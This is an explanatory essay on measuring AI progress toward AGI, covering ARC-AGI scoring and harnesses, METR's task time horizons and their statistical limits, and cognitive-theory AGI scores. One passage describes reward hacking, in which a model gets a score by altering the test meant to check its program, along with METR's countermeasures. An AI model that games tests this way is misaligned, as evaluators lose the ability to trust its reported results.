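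Small programs built only for these puzzles can also do fairly well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training one from scratch in an hour and a half. It solves 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles, which would have beaten every contest entry before 2024, but it can do nothing else. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger reached 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. Narrow programs can solve some ARC-AGI puzzles, as Goertzel and Wigmore would have expected, so a middling score is weak evidence of general ability.

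### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC Prize released the third version on 25 March 2026. It has 135 small video games, 25 of them public and the rest secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player sees only coloured blocks.

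The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. Apart from the easy opening levels, they aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked whether one program could solve two different games. If that program was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, since someone who quickly works out the rules wastes few moves. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is

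$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has six levels and people need 20 actions for each. An AI system finishes the first five in 20, 25, 40, 40 and 80 actions but never finishes the sixth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0.25, 0.06 and 0, and its score for the game is about 21%, despite finishing five of the six levels.

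When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the secret games. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that for every game, at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished every level. Most individual attempts failed, even on the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the public game they were playing in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest.

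A group can meet this standard even if its members usually fail. If each person independently had a 42% chance of finishing each game, about 96% of the games would have at least two finishers in a group of ten. ARC Prize also revised or dropped games that too few people could finish, so the final figure had to be 100%.

The players were nearly 500 members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles, but they were not a random sample of adults. It excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. No one saw the same game twice.

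ARC Prize at first compared the number of actions a system took on each level with that of the second-best human player. Critics, including some in lairv's Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3*, objected that ordinary people don't play like this. ARC Prize later switched to the median of those who finished the level, which raised scores by about half a percentage point. The baseline still excludes people who got stuck on the level, so a system that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player and done much better than the typical player. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

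ARC Prize checked that at least two people could solve each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle within two attempts. In an independent study, 1,729 people recruited online attempted ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they averaged 76% on the practice puzzles and 64% on the harder public test. Leading models have scored higher than the average person on all three versions of ARC-AGI.

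### The same model with a better memory

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by the 7.8% because GPT-5.6 Sol had already finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. They concluded that much of the problem came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at about 40 screens at most.

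OpenAI changed two settings. It let the model keep its reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced the deletion with a summary of earlier play, a method it calls compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The changes narrowed the model's gap with the average tester, whose score was estimated at 48%, from about 35 percentage points to about 10.

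NVIDIA (2026) reported a larger jump that August. Its agent system, AVO, gave Claude Opus 5 a lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled. NVIDIA says this raised the model's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% is for the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Opus 5's record-setting score on the benchmark as 30.2%, which matches NVIDIA's starting figure. If that score came from the secret games, as official scores do, part of the gain came from switching to easier games.

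High scores on the public games are weak evidence because developers can study those games. To show this, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes another harness, which has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens. It scored about 99%, after its developers used a stronger model to rerun the games that had gone badly and kept the better result. ARC Prize had also found that a harness developed on three games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one other game but left it at 0% on another.

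ARC Prize had at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores, arguing that a future AGI should not need help designed for the task. After OpenAI's experiment, Chollet ruled out harnesses that developers build for ARC-AGI or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that all of a company's customers can use. ARC Prize then built a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses those settings.

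In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the secret games with both. Developers can set how much a model reasons before each action, and the results for different amounts show why the choice of harness matters:

| Amount of reasoning | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

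The amount of reasoning the model does hardly affects its performance with the Provider Adapter. It has a large effect in the standard harness, where a little reasoning is worse than none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they answer different questions. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it allows a like-for-like comparison. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The choice can make a large difference, as these scores from Faisal's report on the December results show:

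| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Provider Adapter seems the better choice for judging whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and Chollet's definition doesn't require a machine to do without that memory. The standard scores still indicate how well a model decides what to write down, which is a useful but narrower skill.

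With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that could finish the games would need many more actions than people.

The score is based on actions and doesn't account for money spent. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. The score also doesn't account for what a model learned before the game began. To allow for this, the ARC-AGI-3 games use only core knowledge, but a model trained on a great deal of code and writing about games may still start with more relevant experience than any of the human players.

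### Can a test that keeps being replaced measure distance?

ARC Prize's supporters say that each version exposed a real gap in AI systems' abilities and then showed when an advance closed it. Their best example is the first version, ARC-AGI-1, on which scores stayed low while developers made language models bigger, then rose sharply when they trained models to reason. This training proved useful far beyond grid puzzles, since reasoning models won Olympiad gold seven months after o3's result. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark at the time that precisely identified this change. That is doubtful, because on the day it announced o3, OpenAI also reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%.

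ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that the earlier versions also predicted and tracked the rise of coding agents. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose in late 2025 as coding agents became much more useful. But scores on many other tests were rising too, so the timing is little evidence that ARC-AGI-2 was especially good at detecting the change.

ARC-AGI-3 has a weaker record as a warning signal. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it in July 2026, the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks open since the 1970s. The low score was therefore a poor guide to how close AI was to doing original research.

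Critics' more basic objection is that a test cannot show how far AI systems still have to go if its designers replace it every time those systems beat it. The designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on each version start near zero. A rise from 3% to 91% on one version and then from 0.5% to 100% on the next would look the same whether AI systems had one gap left or fifty.

ARC Prize replies that the series is supposed to work this way, because the tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which moves as AI improves. When it announced the second version, ARC Prize (2025) said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This gives the series an end point, and it explains why the organisation can treat a low score as proof that AGI has not arrived without treating a high score as proof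 that it has. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result.

The critics' main point still holds under this reply, however, because defining a finish line does not show how far away it is. It would also be hard to confirm that the line had been reached, since designers might fail to find new tasks only because they had not searched hard or widely enough. ARC-AGI-3, for example, involves no language or physical movement, and none of its tasks should take more than about 20 minutes. If physical tasks such as the coffee test count, a gap clearly remains.

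ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one year and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. This trend fits the view that the gap between current AI and AGI is closing quickly. But AI companies also focus much more on the series than they did in 2019, which would shorten the time each new version lasts even if the remaining gap were large.

Choosing the tasks without looking at how models do on them would give a better measure. Each year a group could write several hundred tasks that ordinary people find easy, give them to the best models, and publish the share that the models fail. If the share fell from 40% to 10% to 2%, that would be evidence that the gap was closing, at least for the kinds of task the group thought of. ARC Prize's method of keeping the tasks that models fail is better for finding weaknesses to work on, but it doesn't show how common those weaknesses are.

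ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. There are already plans for a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026).

Invention may be harder to fit into the series than puzzles and games were. The first three versions could use ordinary people as the standard because they can solve the tasks within minutes. Few people invent anything important in a 90-minute session, and inventors often need years of training first. ARC-AGI-4 could keep its human baseline by using small inventions that anyone could make, but its scores may then provide little evidence about scientific discovery. Testing important inventions would require comparing AI with experts, so the benchmark would no longer measure what is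 easy for people and hard for machines.

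## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by the length of tasks

Each version of ARC-AGI has its own scale, so the series cannot show how far AI has come since 2019. METR puts models of every generation on one scale by measuring a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week.

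METR's graph of these figures is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, The New York Times compared the graph to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, and the graph helped win support for slowing AI development. Unlike a count of components, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, which people it timed and which curve it fitted.

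### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic way to score the result. Five of them show the range:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
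| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

They then timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. These people had about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person raises less than they would raise an ordinary average. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The timing took 2,529 hours in all. On the tasks of a minute or more, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

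Each model attempted each task about eight times. The longer a task took people, the less often models completed it, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half.

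### A worked example

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong. These two points fix the whole curve. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so $(137/25)^\beta = 4$, which makes $\beta$ about 0.815. For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, the curve gives

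$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (480/137)^{0.815}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2.78} \approx 26\%$$

That figure depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which a model runs the same risk of failure for every minute the task takes a human. GPT-5's chance of success would then halve with every additional 137 minutes of task length.

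| Human time for the task | Logistic curve | Half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 40 hours | 9% | less than 0.001% |

The two curves are close for short tasks, but at 40 hours one predicts a small chance of success for GPT-5 and the other practically none. A time horizon is therefore weak evidence about how a model will do on much longer tasks.

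GPT-5's success rate of about one in four on eight-hour tasks is an average, and its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only the task's length mattered. Trying a failed task again therefore often doesn't help.

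### What the number does not mean

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so GPT-5 might need only half an hour for a task at its horizon. A model could also run all night without finishing a task that takes a person twenty minutes.

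A large amount of work is not necessarily a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. In a typical long task, each step depends on the last, as when each fix to a complicated program exposes another bug.

The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving outside contractors some repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and the AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A repair that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half, so a model with an eight-hour horizon is still far from being able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

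The figure also does not apply to other kinds of work. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 changed little, to about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

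Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. With the new tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also switched to a different harness, but this mattered far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Three models that METR ran on the new tasks in both harnesses had almost the same horizons in each.

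Doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January revision, put the current pace at about tenfold a year. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power and its use could no longer grow so quickly.

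That slowdown had not appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, its main results are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A rough calculation gives a similar rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and reaching 40 hours from there takes about 4.4 doublings. Astra came out 17 months later, which makes 3.8 months per doubling.

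However, there is no sign of further acceleration, because a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between January's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

### Running out of long tasks

With progress this fast, models soon solve most of the tasks in a set. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest tasks in the set, which took people about 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks rated at more than eight hours, and she calls the set "nearly saturated".

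The interval is so wide because, to find where success drops to 50%, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. If few tasks are hard enough that the model usually fails them, one or two results can move the estimate by many hours.

The lengths of the longest tasks were uncertain. In the January revision, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

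The November update deals with this by adding more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Timing people on such tasks is very expensive. If half of all attempts fail, as they did in the original study, getting four successful timings for a single 100-hour task would take about 800 hours of skilled labour, almost a third of the total for all the original tasks. Estimating the times is more practical, but any error in the estimates carries over into the time horizon. "About a working week" is therefore a rougher figure than GPT-5's 137 minutes.

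### The trend is firmer than the level

METR treats each task's length as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on LessWrong in late November, reanalysed the data without this assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons changed much more.

METR bases a task's length on the times of people who finish it, and counting failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, while two others are still stuck after six. METR would rate the task at about two and a half hours. If the task is really longer than that, a model that completes it should have a longer time horizon.

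People also work at different speeds. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true value of the November figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time would not change, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratio between any two models' horizons the same.

One possible error could also affect the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, they would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models more than those of older models, and the real doubling time would be shorter than its estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

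### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's graph has a logarithmic scale, so going from three minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it is. They used item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In a simplified form, their model is

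$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the ability of the AI system and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to assuming that $f$ is a straight line, so that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces.

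The line was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. A model needs only a small improvement to get from two-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to five hours. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the two approaches on tasks they had held back, their approach predicted AI success better on all twelve scores they used.

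This changes the meaning of some jumps on the graph, especially for models with time horizons between two and 15 minutes, but the overall rise remains. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's ability $\alpha$ instead of its time horizon and stretched the scale to match, the result was almost identical to METR's graph. They suggest that METR may have been measuring ability on these tasks fairly well, even where its conversion into minutes and hours is inaccurate.

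The conversion matters more for the future. Nobody knows the shape of $f$ far beyond 30 hours, and it could have another flat stretch. If a 300-hour project is barely harder for AI than a 30-hour one, the time horizon will grow tenfold after a modest improvement. If $f$ becomes steeper, the graph will level off even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

### Can developers game it?

METR has so few long tasks that a developer would need to improve on only a handful to raise its model's time horizon. METR has described its tasks in some detail and published examples, so a company could train its models on similar ones. Automatic scoring makes this easier because it suits reinforcement learning.

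A model can also cheat without its developer's help through reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work, for instance by altering the test meant to check its program. METR searches the records of each evaluation for reward hacking, with software and by hand, and several people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result. In January it rewrote or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. It also keeps some tasks private and, when it tests open models, requires the companies that run them not to keep the data.

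These precautions protect against leaked answers and cheating, but they cannot stop a company from training on similar tasks. The best evidence that the trend does not depend on METR's own tasks comes from other tests. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, and again found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 70 days. They caution that the times they used for how long humans take on its easiest tasks were probably too low, which would make growth look faster than it was. SWE-bench is also a standard target for AI companies. The result shows that the trend extends to another programming benchmark, but not how far it extends beyond programming.

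### Work that needs judgement

*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. It attributes this to companies concentrating on these subjects, where a computer can check the answer, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the situation changed while the model was working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. A program can pass all its tests and still be too badly organised to use, and in later work METR found that performance fell substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

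The November update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Press accounts of the design task conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America's two statements can both be true, because a design might just meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would choose to use. The ratings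 suggest that models have improved at this kind of work within a year but still perform much worse on it than on checkable tasks.

Such ratings are much harder to turn into a trend, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who has long argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

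### The gap inside AI companies

AI companies can test their models on work their own employees need done. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for such work with the time horizons METR's method would imply. For the same models at 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the implied horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work comes to about 12 minutes.

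Naam did not have METR's measurements for these models and estimated them from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The estimates look too high. METR's November update gives recent models a 50% time horizon of about a working week, and Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter. This suggests an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, and a gap of 35 to 50 times instead of 133.

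Much of the remaining gap could come from whose completion times are used. If OpenAI's times are those of employees who know the project well, they would be far shorter than a newcomer's, just as the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would be very short however capable it was.

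OpenAI's results at 50% support this explanation. Its agents' 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. That is more than ten times their 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, a much larger ratio than METR found on its own tasks. Impossible tasks would produce this larger ratio.

Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict. A difference in whose time is used to measure task length would not explain this, because it would make every figure shorter without slowing its growth. Impossible tasks could slow the growth by capping the success rate, but AI may also simply be improving more slowly at everyday research than on METR's tests. Four months of data from one company are not enough to decide between these explanations. The same figures from other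 companies over several years would test METR's trend better than any new benchmark.

### Forecasts from the trend

So far, most people who extrapolated METR's trend have underestimated it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) projected that if the trend continued for two to four more years, AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. On METR's own tasks, the leading models reached that length in about 20 months.

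On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a forecast of the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the longest horizon would be below 40 hours.

Five weeks later METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. This was half of Cotra's median forecast, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months of the year would reach it. On 5 March Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

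The January forecast was too low, since the November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of the forecast's likely range. But the corrected forecast may be too high. If Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December would have a horizon of about 80 hours, though the November figure is uncertain enough that 100 hours is still possible. Cotra's revision shows how hard it is to learn from a single new result with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

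Kwa and colleagues' main extrapolation reached a more distant target, a time horizon of one month (167 working hours), between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would give an even chance of reaching it in 2027. Two more doublings from the 40 hours of September 2026 would almost reach it, at 160 hours. That would take until about spring 2027 at the recent pace, or late 2027 if growth fell back to one doubling every seven months. Both dates are earlier than the range in the main extrapolation.

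Such calculations assume that whatever has driven the growth will continue. The fusion triple product grew exponentially for decades, then stalled when progress required a much larger machine. Kwa and colleagues write that the AI trend could also slow if companies cannot keep increasing their computing power, or speed up if AI helps with AI research.

### Would a horizon of months mean AGI?

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because of a proposal by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo defined a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most people with relevant knowledge who have a month to do a task, and argued that it would be better than people at founding companies, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee needs to become useful, so a system that can do a month's work might also be able to learn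 how a company works.

A one-month horizon on METR's graph would mean much less, because Ngo's definition covers intellectual tasks in general, while METR's main set covers software and research, and a 50% horizon allows the system to fail half the time. It may not be possible to extend the graph to all the work AGI would have to do, since a time horizon has little meaning where the time a task takes people does not predict whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time was a poor guide to AI success, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

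Cotra raises a different doubt, about whether very long tasks exist. Debugging one program for an hour is a single task, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A project that takes one person a month usually divides into parts that several people could do at once, and a project of several years almost always does. Cotra suggests that most large software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

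If this is right, an AI system that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to do projects of any size. Some copies would manage the project, dividing up the work and keeping records, while others did the parts. The time horizon would then rise sharply without further improvement in the underlying model. This would appear as a flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's conversion line.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because team members rely on a shared, unwritten sense of the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for strangers to carry it out might itself take two months. But AI agents cost little to run and can keep doing tedious work, so they can write far more documentation than people would. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need, since adding people doesn't speed up the steps that have to happen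 in order.

Cotra thought that a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture for a year might count as a real year-long task. Within months, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days. At least in mathematics, the fact that people have spent years on a problem no longer shows that it is out of reach for AI.

METR's scale also has no obvious point that marks AGI. Kwa and colleagues remark that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, but an exponential trend never reaches infinity. The people they timed did not have infinite horizons either. They failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, in some cases perhaps because they gave up. If METR had scored them as it scores models, their time horizon might have been only a few hours. The best models passed that level in early 2026, which did not settle whether they were AGI.

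## AGI scores built from theories of human cognition

Psychology offers one way to define the end point that METR's scale lacks. Researchers can list the abilities that make up human intelligence, test an AI system on each, and call the system an AGI once it matches people on all of them. The results look more like a percentage of progress than a time horizon does, but their meaning depends on the list of abilities, the tests and the method of combining the scores.

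### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a grid that rates a system's performance separately from its generality. Each performance level is defined by comparison with people, and a system can reach it on a narrow task or across a wide range of tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
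| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or slightly better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

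To reach a general level, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, so a chess program cannot move toward AGI by getting better at chess. But the grid doesn't include a list of cognitive tasks, so nobody can tell whether a system has mastered most of them. Burnell and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the grid, write that it remains unclear how to judge how far AI systems are from human abilities.

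### A score out of 100

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues supplied a list of abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory over a century by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, someone's vocabulary predicts their general knowledge better than it predicts how fast they can find a symbol on a crowded page. The theory therefore puts vocabulary and general knowledge under one broad ability and search speed under another. It places general intelligence above the broad abilities and dozens of narrow abilities below them. Most major intelligence tests now follow this structure.

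Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a tenth of the total, and defined 100% as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
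| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out who in a story knows what | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
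| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some of the tasks are existing tests for people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which is the rule, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero on this test. Other tasks are adapted from human tests. Psychologists test memory for stories by asking people to retell one after a delay, and the AI version asks a chatbot to summarise the ending of a novel draft the user showed it the day before.

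The tasks are descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can write new questions or reword old ones, which protects against contamination, but people have to grade the answers, and two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 100% mark as mastery of everything tested, a higher standard than having a college degree. It is not the measured score of any group of people.

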